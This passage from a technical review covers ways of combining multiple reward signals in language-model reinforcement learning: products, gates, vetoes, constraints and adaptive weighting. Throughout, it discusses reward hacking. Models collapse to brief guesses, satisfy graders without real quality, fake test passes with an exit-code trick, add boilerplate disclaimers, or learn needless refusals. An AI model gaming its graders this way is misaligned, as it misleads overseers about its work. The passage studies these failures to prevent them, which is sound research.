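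It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from multiplying the scores. The safe-completion version also learned from different worked examples and received credit for indirect help, which developers could also include in a sum. The experiment compared this version with refusal training, but comparing it with a version trained on the sum of the same two scores would have been more informative about the effect of multiplying.

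The product is also less strict than the stated aim of maximising helpfulness within the safety policy. A very helpful answer with a safety score of 0.6 scores higher than a half-helpful answer that is perfectly safe. The method therefore relies on the safety grader to give very low scores to anything the developers want to exclude.

### Adding logarithms

Taking logarithms turns a product into a sum. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, used this to make a sum of reward-model scores behave like a product. They count a response as good on a quality if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response. If the response has a score of $r_i$ on quality $i$ and the reference has $r_i^{\text{ref}}$, the standard model of preferences puts the probability of this at $\sigma(r_i-r_i^{\text{ref}})$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$.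 The training reward is

$$u=\sum_i\log\sigma\bigl(r_i-r_i^{\text{ref}}\bigr).$$

If judgements about the different qualities are independent for any given response, $u$ is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good on all of them.

Suppose one response has a 90% chance of being good on each of two qualities, and another has chances of 45% and 99%. Their raw scores have the same total, so training on the raw sum favours neither. But the first has an 81% chance of being good on both qualities, and the second has a 45% chance. With a drift penalty of strength 1, training on $u$ multiplies the ratio of the first response's probability to the second's by about 1.8.

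The derivative of $u$ shows why. A small gain on one score raises $u$ in proportion to the probability that the response is *not* good on that quality. For the lopsided response, these probabilities are 0.55 and 0.01, so a small gain on its weak quality raises $u$ 55 times as much as the same gain on its strong one.

Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They compared the transformed sum with the best-performing weighted sums of the raw scores. The transformed sum produced more responses that beat the starting model's median on both qualities, as judged by a larger reward model. It did so even when the policy had moved little from its starting point, where reward hacking is rare, so at least part of the benefit seems to come from better balance between the two qualities. The advantage was largest after heavy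 optimisation, where the transform also helps by giving very little extra reward for raising a score that is already high.

The results depend on the reference responses, which act as weights. If a reference is too low, the reward levels off while the response still needs improvement. If it is too high, the transform does almost nothing, because $\log\sigma(z)$ is close to a straight line when $z$ is far below zero. For a response far below both references, a gain in one quality can therefore still offset a nearly equal loss in the other. Using one fixed reference value for every prompt gave worse results than using the raw scores.

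The transform also has no effect with two pass-or-fail graders under GRPO. In the version that Li and colleagues tested, each pass raises the reward by 2, whichever grader the response passes. The possible totals are evenly spaced, as in a plain sum, so GRPO's standardising produces the same advantages as the sum would. Models trained this way were about as inaccurate as those trained on the average.

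### Vetoes and switches

Some rubrics label certain criteria as indispensable. The instructions for writing rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), for example, define an essential criterion as one whose omission invalidates the response. A weighted sum does not enforce that definition because, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out, a response can fail a critical criterion and make up the lost points on easier ones.

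A veto prevents this. *CARE* (2026), on revising rubrics for training, multiplies the rubric score $r$ by a set of pass-or-fail checks $s_j$:

$$r_{\text{veto}}=r\prod_j s_j.$$

Under the chest-pain rubric described earlier, a response that earns both positive scores but states a diagnosis as certain gets 0.5. If developers make the diagnosis criterion a veto, the same response gets 0. *V-Rubrics* (2026), on models that work with images, combines a veto with a weighted sum. Its reward adds credit for the final answer to credit for the rubric, and a confirmed pitfall cancels both.

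*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a milder option in which a group of criteria earns credit only if the response meets them all. If advising someone to seek care and naming other warning signs formed one 8-point item, a response that did only one would earn none of the 8 points but could still earn credit for other items.

There is little evidence on what vetoes contribute. *CARE* cites good results from earlier rubric training with vetoes, including the work that produced Rubicon-Preview, a 30-billion-parameter model. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), Rubicon-Preview did better than its base model on several open-ended tests but worse on instruction-following tests. Its training involved many other changes, so neither result can be attributed to the veto.

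Developers can also switch between scores. For its Llama 2 models, released in 2023, Meta trained separate reward models for safety and helpfulness, with scores $R_s$ and $R_h$. The combined score was

$$R=\begin{cases}R_s&\text{if the prompt is marked as risky or } R_s<0.15,\\R_h&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Once a response to an ordinary prompt clears the threshold, extra safety doesn't raise its reward, so overcautious answers have no advantage. But the reward can drop when the safety score rises past the threshold. An unhelpful response with $R_h=0.05$ gets 0.14 if its safety score is 0.14, but 0.05 if its safety score rises to 0.16.

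### Gating on a trusted signal

Li and colleagues propose trust-anchored gating, in which one signal, the anchor, controls credit for all the others. If $r_a$ is the anchor's score and the sums run over the other signals, the reward is

$$R=r_a\,\frac{1+\sum_k\lambda_k r_k}{1+\sum_k\lambda_k}.$$

With correctness as the anchor, brevity as the only other signal and $\lambda=1$, a wrong answer gets 0, a long correct answer gets 0.5 and a brief correct answer gets 1. This is half the conditional reward $a+ab$ from the GDPO experiments, so the gate is not new, but the method for choosing the anchor and the proof about where training leads are.

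Theorem 2 uses the same three-action model as Theorem 1. If correctness is the anchor, $\lambda$ is positive, the primary success rate $\rho$ is above zero and the compatibility $\eta$ is below 1, then the probability of the primary action tends to 1 from any starting policy. A brief wrong answer gets the lowest possible reward, so its advantage is never positive. The primary and auxiliary actions are equally likely to earn both rewards, but only the primary action can also earn credit for correctness alone. With $\eta=0.1$, $\rho=0.9$ and $\lambda=1$, the primary action is worth 0.505 and the auxiliary action 0.1.

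The theorem relies on the same simplifications as Theorem 1, and the process it describes can be very slow. One calculated run with $\rho=0.1$ and $\eta=0.95$ took 1.2 million updates. In this model the gate protects correctness, but the theorem does not guarantee shorter answers, because its proof also covers $\lambda=0$, which amounts to training on correctness alone.

In GRPO, the gate removes the problem with small weights. When a group has no correct answer, every response gets zero, so brevity cannot influence the update.

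The table gives pass@4 for the mathematics runs. The constrained runs used a Lagrange multiplier, an adjustable weight explained below.

| Setting | Correctness alone | Minimum | Constrained | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, brief | 0.481 | 0.142 | 0.140 | 0.453 |
| Qwen3-4B, brief | 0.634 | 0.219 | 0.222 | 0.581 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, negative | 0.481 | 0.387 | 0.035 | 0.494 |
| Qwen3-4B, negative | 0.634 | 0.051 | 0.040 | 0.632 |

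With the gate and the brevity signal, Qwen3-4B's responses averaged 175 tokens, 44% fewer than the 310 tokens under correctness alone. The smaller model's responses were 33% shorter. With the negative-answer signal, both models gave negative answers about as rarely as with correctness alone. The gate also worked in programming, where pass@4 ranged from 0.008 below to 0.030 above its level under the test reward alone. With the 60-millisecond speed reward, the programs ran in about 11% to 14% less time.

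Qwen3-4B's single-attempt accuracy still fell, from 50.3% with a reward for correctness alone to 43.8% with the gate, and the share of attempts that were both short and wrong rose from 8% to 37%. A wrong answer gets zero at any length, so the gate does not discourage short attempts on problems that the model fails to solve. If training on easier problems shortens the model's attempts, it may shorten them on hard problems too.

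Changing $\lambda$ made little difference. On Qwen3-1.7B, values from 0.25 to 4 gave accuracies between 25.4% and 28.2%, compared with 31.0% for correctness alone. One reason may be that GRPO still cancels the weight in some groups. If all eight answers to a prompt are correct and seven are brief, the long one gets an advantage of −2.65 for any positive $\lambda$, the same as if it were the only wrong answer.

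### Choosing the anchor

Most developers would pick correctness as the anchor without a test. Li and colleagues offer a test for cases where the choice is less clear. They train the model on each signal alone for 300 steps, discard these trial models, and choose the signal that moved the policy least. For a trial model $\pi_k$ and the starting model $\pi_0$, they measure the movement as

$$\frac{\text{average divergence } D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_k\,\|\,\pi_0)}{\text{average length of the responses from }\pi_k}.$$

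The reasoning is that shortcuts such as bare guesses are very rare in the starting model, so a signal that rewards them pulls the policy far from its usual behaviour. The divergence is measured on responses from the trial model, which contain the shortcut if training has found one. The reverse divergence uses responses from the starting model, where the shortcut hardly ever appears. For Qwen3-4B, the chosen divergence was 4.18 for brevity and 1.01 for correctness, while the reverse was 0.15 and 0.68 and would have led to brevity being selected.

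The test selected correctness in every setting, and the other signal moved the policy between 2.8 and 23 times as far. But the test measures how unusual a behaviour is, which is only a rough guide to whether it is a shortcut. In the simple model with three actions, a trial run that ends up always taking one action has a divergence equal to minus the logarithm of that action's starting probability. If the model starts with a 45% chance of guessing and a 5% chance of working through the problem, the divergences are 0.8 and 3.0, so the test selects the signal that rewards guessing.

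The result can also depend on whether the test divides divergence by response length. If the brevity run for Qwen3-4B ended with nine-token responses and the correctness run with 300-token responses, the total divergences would be about 38 and 303, and a test using those totals would have selected brevity.

The gate works only when one signal should take priority over the others. Li and colleagues leave cases with several primary signals, or none, to future work. An assistant scored on helpfulness and harmlessness may well be such a case.

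### Why the minimum failed

With pass-or-fail graders, the minimum gives no reward for a brief wrong answer. But Qwen3-4B learned to give nine-token guesses when trained on the minimum of correctness and brevity. The table compares the average reward that three policies would earn under the minimum and under the gate with $\lambda=1$.

| Policy (Qwen3-4B) | Share correct | Reward under the minimum | Reward under the gate |
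|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on correctness alone | 0.503 | 0.118 | 0.311 |
| Nine-token guesses, trained on the minimum | 0.205 | 0.205 | 0.205 |
| Trained with the gate | 0.438 | 0.332 | 0.385 |

A long correct answer gets no reward under the minimum. Every guess is brief and about a fifth are right, so guessing gets more reward than solving half the problems at length. Under the gate, solving problems at length gets more reward than guessing, so training favors learning to solve them before learning to be brief.

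Guessing is still not the best policy under the minimum, since the model trained with the gate would earn 0.332 under it, about 60% more than the model trained to maximise it. Training on the minimum probably missed this better policy because only 0.3% of Qwen3-4B's initial responses were both correct and brief. If all prompts were equally hard, a group of eight responses would contain a correct and brief one about 2% of the time, and a correct one of any length 33% of the time. The gate gives partial credit for long correct answers, so training has something to reinforce in the meantime.

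The minimum did badly with the negative-answer signal for a related reason. Only about 5% of the problems have a negative answer. On the rest, every response got zero, so the reward did not discourage wrong negative answers. The smaller model learned more slowly than under correctness alone, and the larger one collapsed and gave negative answers 76% of the time.

### Constraints and Lagrange multipliers

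Developers may find it easier to set a limit, such as an average safety score of at least 0.95, than to choose a weight. Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2023) trains a model for helpfulness subject to a limit on its harm score.

Methods of this kind usually turn the limit into a weight. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) writes the combined reward as

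$$S_\lambda=\sum_k w_kR_k+\sum_j\lambda_jR_j.$$

The first sum covers the qualities to maximise, with fixed weights. The second covers the qualities with limits. Each $\lambda_j$ is a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that rises while the model breaks the limit and falls, though never below zero, while the model meets it. If the limit on average score $j$ is $b_j$, a typical update is

$$\lambda_j\leftarrow\max\bigl\{0,\ \lambda_j+\alpha\,(b_j-\text{average of }R_j)\bigr\}.$$

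Suppose the limit is 0.95, the multiplier is 1 and the step size $\alpha$ is 2. If average safety is 0.85, the multiplier rises to 1.2. It keeps rising until average safety reaches 0.95.

At any moment, the model still trains on a weighted sum. With a weight of 1 on helpfulness and a multiplier of 1 on safety, the borderline answer about cleaning products scores 1.6 and the general advice scores 1.5. The general advice scores higher once the multiplier exceeds 1.25. At a multiplier of 3, the flat refusal also beats the borderline answer, 3.1 to 2.8, so a multiplier that rises too far can encourage needless refusals.

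The limit applies to an average, so it does not rule out any particular response. A model that gives perfectly safe answers 95% of the time and dangerous ones otherwise meets a limit of 0.95. A product or a gate would give each dangerous answer zero reward.

*Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) tested a constraint on the simple problem of choosing between two existing answers to each prompt in a safety dataset. The policy had to maximise a safety score while keeping average helpfulness above a floor. Training raised the safety score from −1.90 to −1.60 and cut the shortfall in helpfulness from 0.239 to 0.0006. The policy met the floor on about 7,000 new prompts. Learned reward models supplied all of these scores. The policy could not invent a shortcut to a high score, because it only chose between given answers.

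Moskovitz and colleagues, also in 2023, used constraints to stop optimisation before it did harm. As training raises a reward model's score, true quality may improve at first and then decline. They looked for the score at which the decline begins, called the proxy point, and trained the language model to reach that score without exceeding it. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) locates the point by training a model on the reward and plotting its scores against those from a more reliable "gold" reward model. Wang and colleagues note a drawback of setting the limits this way, which is that it requires ground-truth judgements.

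In the original method, a smooth function keeps the multipliers between −1 and 1, so a score that has gone too far can receive a negative weight. According to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization*, this function also makes the multipliers change more slowly, so a weight can stay high for too long after the model has met the limit. The paper therefore replaces the function with a simple cut-off.

### Was the constrained run a fair test?

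Li and colleagues adapted the method of Moskovitz and colleagues to two pass-or-fail rewards, applying the limit to the auxiliary signal. For the brevity runs, the reward was correctness plus $\nu$ times brevity. The multiplier $\nu$ started at 0.5 and rose only while fewer than half of the responses were brief. Once nearly all responses are brief, $\nu$ falls by about 0.025 per step and reaches zero in about 20 steps, after which the model trains on correctness alone.

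Qwen3-4B did not recover. Its constrained run ended with a pass@4 of 0.222 and nine-token responses, while training the original model on correctness alone gave a pass@4 of 0.634. This is good evidence that a model can get stuck using a shortcut. If a model almost never works through a problem, GRPO has very few reasoned answers to reinforce, even when correctness is the only reward.

The constrained run also did badly by its own standard, which was to maximise correctness while keeping at least half of the responses brief. The constrained model was right only 20.6% of the time. The model trained with the gate was right 43.8% of the time and kept 70.5% of its responses brief, so a much better policy met the limit, but the constrained training did not find it.

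Even so, the experiment was not a fair test of constraints in general. A developer worried about losing correctness would set a floor for it, so that the weight on correctness rose as accuracy fell. The adapted version also kept $\nu$ from going below zero, so unlike the original method, it could not push brevity back down after overshooting the target.

The constrained version failed in only some settings. With a brevity reward, its accuracy on two Llama models stayed above 60%, close to the gate's 65.7% and 62.7%, while training on correctness alone reached 76.6% on both. With the negative-answer signal, the constrained version collapsed on both models.

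A floor for correctness might still have failed under GRPO. The weight on correctness has no effect in a group without a correct answer, however large it becomes. The weight would also start to rise only after accuracy had dropped below the floor, when such groups may already be common. Li and colleagues did not test such a floor.

### Rare successes and unreliable gates

A reward that requires success on every measure becomes harder to learn from as developers add measures. Suppose a model passes each of five graders 30% of the time, independently. It passes all five only 0.24% of the time, so a group of eight responses contains a full success about 2% of the time. A gate on one of the five is much easier to learn from, because 94% of groups contain at least one response that passes it. But if the model almost never passes that grader, the gate is as hard to learn from as the minimum.

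Vetoes also make grader errors more harmful, because one mistaken verdict can reduce the whole reward to zero instead of changing one term in a weighted sum. If a response has to pass ten checks, and each wrongly fails a good response 5% of the time, about 40% of good responses would get zero reward, assuming the errors are independent. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) tries to catch faulty criteria before training starts. Several models write a rubric for the same question, and a merging step keeps only the items that most of them support. The instructions also require the reference answer to satisfy every essential item, and count any failure as a mistake in the rubric.

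Mistakes in the other direction can be worse, because a response that fools the gate's grader can then earn all the other rewards. Suppose passing the tests is the anchor and speed is the other signal. A program that used the exit-code trick from the Anthropic experiment on cheating would seem to pass and run quickly, so it would earn the full reward.

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that a model can meet a safety criterion, such as advising the user to consult a doctor, by adding a standard disclaimer without really addressing safety. Using that criterion as a gate would make the disclaimer compulsory, but the rest of the advice could still be dangerous.

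A more accurate grader does not help with faults that the rubric leaves out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports a medical experiment in which training made answers more complete but less accurate and much less concise. Strong judges using the rubric still preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. The veto system in *CARE* is meant to ensure that gaming can never raise the reward, but it can do this only for kinds of gaming that someone has already noticed and written a check for.

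## Detecting substitution during training and adjusting the weights

Developers cannot tell from a rising total score whether a model is improving at everything or getting better at some things and worse at others. To find out, they have to track each score separately and measure something that training does not reward. Several recent methods use the separate scores to adjust each score's weight during training.

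### Watching the separate scores

The simplest check is to plot the average of each signal next to the total reward. In the collapse that Yuan and colleagues diagnosed, the total kept rising while accuracy fell by about two thirds in five steps. A developer who plotted only the total would have thought the run was succeeding. Response length dropped sharply at the same time, so it is also worth plotting.

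Averages do not show which scores occur together. If half of the responses are correct and half are brief, the model may be producing the profiles $(1,1)$ and $(0,0)$ equally often, or $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ equally often. It earns each score at the expense of the other only in the second case. Counting how often each profile occurs distinguishes the two cases, and three pass-or-fail graders produce only eight possible profiles.

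Even without a count, we can sometimes work out from the average scores the minimum share of responses that were wrong but met the other targets. At step 40 of the collapse, 91% of responses were wrong, and the average format and length scores added up to 0.117 less than their maximum of 2. If we treat length as pass-or-fail, at most 11.7% of responses missed either target, so at least 79% were wrong but well formatted and short enough.

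A score that stops rising is harder to interpret. In *SAW*, He, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained small models to call software functions. The correctness reward levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, and the format reward then began its main rise. Yet the trained models got only about a third of the test tasks right, so correctness had stopped improving while the models were still far from mastering the skill.

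All these curves come from the graders used in training, so a model that fools a grader looks the same as one that has improved. Developers also need a measure that training does not reward, such as hidden tests, a grader that looks up sources, or people reading a sample of answers. He et al. tested function calling on a separate benchmark. In a second experiment, on summarising, the same language model judged the summaries in both training and testing, so the higher scores do not rule out gaming.

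### A test by perturbation

Plots can show that one score fell as another rose, but not that the reward for one caused the fall in the other. Developers can test this by changing the weights slightly. They first continue training briefly from a saved checkpoint with the current weights. Then they return to the checkpoint, raise one weight a little, train for the same number of steps and record the difference in every quality. They repeat this for each weight. If $q_i(\mathbf w)$ is the level of quality $i$ after training with weights $\mathbf w$, the effect of raising weight $j$ by $\delta$ is

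$$E_{ij}=q_i(\mathbf w+\delta\,\mathbf e_j)-q_i(\mathbf w),$$

where $\mathbf e_j$ means that only weight $j$ changes. The distortion index tries to predict neglect from the weights, whereas this test measures what training does.

The numbers in this table are invented. Each is the change in a quality, in percentage points, when a weight rises from 1 to 1.1. Suppose that repeated runs give each entry a standard error of 0.4 points.

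| Weight raised | Correctness | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | +1.2 | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| Clarity | +0.9 | +1.5 | −1.1 |
| Brevity | −1.8 | −1.0 | +4.0 |

Improving correctness also improves clarity, and vice versa, so they are complements in production near the current policy. More weight on brevity lowers both, which suggests that brevity is a substitute for them. The entry of −0.2 is too small to distinguish from zero. Brevity also responds most strongly to its own weight, as a score that is easy to raise would.

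The table can guide a change in the weights. If the effects are additive, raising the weight on correctness by 0.1 and lowering the weight on brevity by 0.1 would raise correctness by 3 points and lower brevity by 4.2 points.

Each diagonal entry is also a check for gaming. If the clarity score rises by 1.5 points but readers find the answers no clearer, the model has learned to satisfy the clarity grader.

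How the advantage is computed affects the signs. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the reward, so multiplying every weight by the same number changes nothing, and raising one weight amounts to lowering the others. Suppose two unrelated signals have equal spreads and weights. Raising the second weight by 10% cuts the first signal's correlation with the advantage from 0.71 to 0.67, so the two would look like substitutes even though neither quality interferes with the other. Leaving out the division during the test avoids this.

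Under Lu and Jiang's covariance law, one small step without that division should give a symmetric table if the qualities are the reward signals themselves. In the invented table, brevity harms correctness much more than correctness harms brevity. An imbalance this large would suggest a cause that the one-step law doesn't cover, such as a habit of short answers spreading from easy problems to hard ones.

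### What the test cannot show

Random variation between runs can hide small effects. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 1 point across runs with the same settings, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Measuring a 1-point effect with a standard error of half a point takes eight runs per setting, or 32 short runs for three weights and a baseline.

Lu and colleagues found that runs of REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning method, converged at very different speeds under identical settings. They repeated each run three times and reported the fastest, so it is hard to judge how reliable the differences are.

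An effect can also reverse later in training. In Lu and Jiang's run with the clarity reward alone, accuracy rose before it fell, so a brief test would have suggested that the clarity reward helps accuracy. A negative entry is also ambiguous, since it could reflect either a real limit or interference during learning.

Lu and colleagues ran an experiment that resembles an extreme version of this test. They trained three separate copies of Qwen3-8B, one each for accuracy, clarity and conciseness, much like the single-signal runs for choosing an anchor. The accuracy and clarity models stayed close to each other in Kullback–Leibler divergence, while the conciseness model moved steadily away from both. Lu and colleagues conclude that accuracy and clarity reinforce each other. But divergence measures only how much two models differ, so it shows that training for conciseness changes the model differently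 without showing whether accuracy gets better or worse.

### Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection

Yuan and colleagues propose changing the weights automatically. Their method, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), keeps a running average $\mu_i$ of each score, its standard deviation $\sigma_i$ across responses, and the latest change in the average, $\Delta_i$. With $\bar\mu$ as the mean of the running averages, it calculates three factors:

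$$S_i=\operatorname{softplus}\bigl(k_s(\bar\mu-\mu_i)\bigr),\qquad V_i=1+\lambda\frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i+\epsilon},\qquad P_i=\operatorname{softplus}(-k_p\Delta_i).$$

The softplus function, $\ln(1+e^z)$, is always positive and grows with $z$. The shortfall factor $S_i$ is large when a score is below the others, the volatility factor $V_i$ when the score varies a lot relative to its average, and the progress factor $P_i$ when the score is stagnant or falling. With $K$ signals, the new weight is

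$$w_i=K\,\frac{S_iV_iP_i}{\sum_j S_jV_jP_j}.$$

Here is one update with the settings from the mathematics experiment, $k_s=k_p=5$, $\lambda=1$ and $\epsilon=0.001$. The averages and changes are invented, and all three scores are pass-or-fail.

| | Accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running average | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Standard deviation | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Latest change | −0.01 | +0.02 | +0.02 |
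| Shortfall factor | 2.13 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Volatility factor | 2.99 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Progress factor | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Product | 4.57 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| New weight | 2.65 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Under equal weights, a wrong answer with good format and length gets a reward of 2, and a correct answer that fails both gets 1. After the update, the wrong answer gets 0.35 and the correct one gets 2.65.

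The volatility factor adds less information than its name suggests. It measures spread among responses, not instability over time, and for a pass-or-fail score

$$\frac{\sigma}{\mu}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\mu}{\mu}}.$$

This ratio depends only on the average. A low score therefore gets extra weight twice, once for its shortfall and once for its volatility.

AMRP also has to act early, while the model still gives some correct answers, because the weight on accuracy has no effect in a group with no correct answers.

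### Which result is better?

Yuan and colleagues compared AMRP against equal weighting and against two rules from an earlier method, DRBO. One rule gives more weight to low scores, and the other to scores that have recently improved. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, averaged over three sets of mathematics problems.

| Weights | Accuracy | Format | Length | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
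| Before training | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Equal and fixed | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Double weight on accuracy, fixed | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 | 80.0 |
| DRBO, more on low scores | 43.5 | 97.0 | 96.9 | 79.2 |
| DRBO, more on improving scores | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 80.7 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

AMRP was the only method in the table that raised accuracy above its starting level, but its mean across the three scores was lower than that of equal weights. If format and length matter equally to a designer, AMRP is better than equal fixed weights only when accuracy counts for more than about 51% of the total, and better than the better DRBO rule only when accuracy counts for more than about 73%. Many designers of a mathematics model would value accuracy that highly, but one whose software rejects badly formatted answers might not.

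Yuan and colleagues attribute the lower format and length scores to problem difficulty. Hard problems need long reasoning, and a response that reaches the 3,000-token limit before closing its final section loses both rewards.

The results do not show how much of the gain comes from adapting the weights. The heaviest fixed weighting gave accuracy twice the weight of each other signal, whereas the worked update gives it 15 times the weight. A fixed weighting with that ratio, or training on accuracy alone, would have been a useful comparison.

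A variant of AMRP that started with double weight on accuracy and then followed the usual updates reached 57.4% instead of 60.7%. AMRP recalculated the weights after every step without using their previous values, so the starting weights affected only the first step. A difference of 3.3 points from so small a change suggests that the runs are sensitive to chance. Removing any one of the three factors lowered accuracy by 3.6 to 4.5 points, which is not much more, and most of each drop came from AIME, which had only 30 different problems. The 23-point gain over equal weights is much harder to attribute to chance.

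AMRP improved both correctness and citation quality in an experiment on answering questions with citations. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, correctness rose from 38.4 under equal weights to 43.7, and citation quality rose from 63.7 to 74.6. If the graders are sound, developers would not have to choose between the two in this experiment.

### Three other methods

Lu and colleagues earlier proposed two forms of dynamic reward weighting. The first keeps the designers' weights but multiplies the total reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2. The factor is larger when the latest checkpoint extends the frontier of scores reached so far. It doesn't change how much of one quality the reward trades for another. Under standard GRPO it should have no effect, because a common factor cancels, but Lu and colleagues report differences under GRPO. With extra weight on accuracy, for example, responses averaged 619 tokens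 instead of 701. If they used the standard form, these differences are probably noise.

The second method works with gradients. Let $\nabla J_i$ be the gradient of objective $i$, the direction in which changing the parameters raises it fastest. Each objective gets an influence score,

$$I_i=\nabla J_i\cdot\sum_k\nabla J_k,$$

and its weight is multiplied by $e^{\eta I_i/\mu}$, where $\eta$ is a step size and $\mu$ limits the change. The weights are then rescaled to add up to 1. An objective gains weight when its gradient is large and agrees with the others. This is very different from helping whichever score is behind. If two easy rewards both push towards brevity and accuracy pulls the other way, accuracy can lose weight.

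In the experiment, the weight on conciseness quickly fell to about 0.2, and most of the weight it lost went to accuracy. Under GRPO, the checkpoints on the frontier averaged 83.6% accuracy and 650 tokens. Fixed weights that favoured accuracy reached the same accuracy with 831 tokens. However, a fixed-weight run in the experiment on the first method averaged 83.7% and 650 tokens, with a different learning-rate schedule and tighter limits on updates. Training settings may therefore matter as much as the changing weights.

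Lu and colleagues found their methods less effective on Ministral 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, where accuracy kept falling as responses became shorter. They suspect that a model needs some ability in every objective before reweighting can help.

SAW uses only the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean:

$$w_i=\frac{\sigma_i/\mu_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j/\mu_j}.$$

This is nearly the same as using AMRP's volatility factor alone. He and colleagues report small gains. On function calling under GRPO, a 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 32.6% to 33.5%, and a 3-billion-parameter model from 36.3% to 36.4%. SAW's main advantage is its speed. Its accuracy was similar to the gradient method's, but it added less than 3% to the time per training step, compared with 159% to 189% for the gradient method.

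The coefficient changes when developers add a constant to a score. SAW makes scores positive by subtracting the lowest possible value. If a score averages 2 with a standard deviation of 1, its coefficient is 0.20 when the lowest possible score is −3, but 0.08 when it is −10, even if no response scores that low.

Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, weight each standardised signal by its spread within the group. With $A_i$ as the advantage calculated from signal $i$ alone, the combined advantage is

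$$A=\frac{\sum_i w_i\sigma_iA_i}{\sum_i w_i\sigma_i}.$$

DVAO ranks the responses in a group exactly as the ordinary weighted total does, although the paper describes the method as giving more influence to signals that carry more information. Since $\sigma_iA_i$ is the score minus its group mean, the numerator is the weighted total minus its own mean. Only the divisor changes, and it makes the update smaller when the signals disagree. In the earlier example of four attempts at the remainder problem, the long correct answer and the brief wrong answers still get equal advantages, now +0.27 instead of +0.58.

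DVAO still did well in the experiments. With Qwen3-4B-Base, it reached 42.2% accuracy and kept 99.9% of responses within the length limit, compared with 39.0% and 96.4% for the plain sum. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it was also slightly better than the sum, but its 47.5% accuracy was below the 52.6% from training on accuracy alone. Since the exchange rate is the same, the gains over the sum must come from the size of the updates or from chance.

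The same experiments show why comparing methods across papers is risky. Qwen3-4B-Base finished GDPO training at 13.4% accuracy, about half its 25.8% before training. But when Yuan and colleagues used an instruction-tuned version of the model, GDPO easily beat the plain sum of rewards.

The methods would divide the weight as follows for the invented scores in the worked update. The gradient method is not included because its weights depend on gradients, which cannot be calculated from the scores.

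| Method | What raises a signal's weight | Share for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed equal weights | Nothing | 33% |
| DVAO | Nothing, in terms of the raw scores | 33% |
| SAW | A large spread relative to the average | 67% |
| AMRP | A low, varied or stagnant score | 88% |

### Does a noisy signal deserve more weight or less?

AMRP and SAW give more weight to a score that varies a lot. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, do the opposite with safety rules. They had a language model rate pairs of responses on ten rules, such as avoiding discrimination. For each rule they calculated the entropy $H$ of its ratings, which is high when the ratings are spread evenly over the possible values. Rules with higher entropy were worse at picking the response that people preferred, with correlations between −0.84 and −0.96 on the datasets tested. ENCORE therefore gives rule $k$ a weight proportional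 to

$$e^{-H_k/\tau},$$

where $\tau$ is 2 by default. A rule whose entropy is higher by 1 gets about 61% as much weight. On the safety part of RewardBench, the resulting reward model chose the better response 88.5% of the time, compared with 85.5% for equal weights. Most of this gain came from one of the five tests, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%.

ENCORE weights rules by how trustworthy they are when building a reward model, and the weights then stay fixed. Li, Chen and colleagues did not train a policy with it. AMRP and SAW instead set weights according to where a policy still has something to learn, and they assume that the scores are reliable.

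A score can vary because the responses differ in quality or because the grader makes mistakes. Only the first kind is worth learning from. Suppose one grader passes half of all responses at random, while two reliable graders' average scores have reached 0.9. The random grader's average is low, its scores vary, and it isn't improving. If all three averages are steady, AMRP gives the random grader about 74% of the weight, although no change in the model could raise its average.

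A good grader can also have high entropy. If one response in every pair is good, a perfect pass-or-fail grader passes half the responses and fails half, which gives the highest possible entropy. A grader that passes everything has zero entropy and gives developers no information. ENCORE also offers a theorem that high-entropy rules receive negligible weight when the weights are learned. But its proof takes "maximally entropic" to mean that a rule does not rate the better response higher, so it assumes the link between entropy and uselessness. The correlation comes from ten rules and may not hold for other graders.

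Measuring reliability directly would be safer. Developers can grade the same responses twice to estimate random error, and compare a sample of the grades with trusted judgements to find consistent mistakes. They could then give more weight to a varied score only if the variation reflects real differences between responses.

### When extra weight invites gaming

Giving more weight to the lowest score helps when the model can improve the quality being graded and the improvement raises the score. It is risky when the model can raise the score more easily in some other way.

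The negative-answer signal is an extreme example. Qwen3-4B started with scores of 4.9% for correctness and 0.5% for negative answers. With the mathematics settings and no recent change in either score, AMRP would give the negative-answer signal about 74% of the weight, so it would start by encouraging the behaviour that ruined the model in the earlier experiments.

The mathematics runs by Yuan and colleagues are a less artificial case. The untrained model scored lowest on format, at 25.6% on the test problems, so a rule that gives more weight to low-scoring objectives would probably favour format first. A model trained with GDPO and DRBO, a rule of this kind, ended with 99.6% on both format and length but only 43.0% accuracy, compared with 52.5% for GDPO with equal weights.

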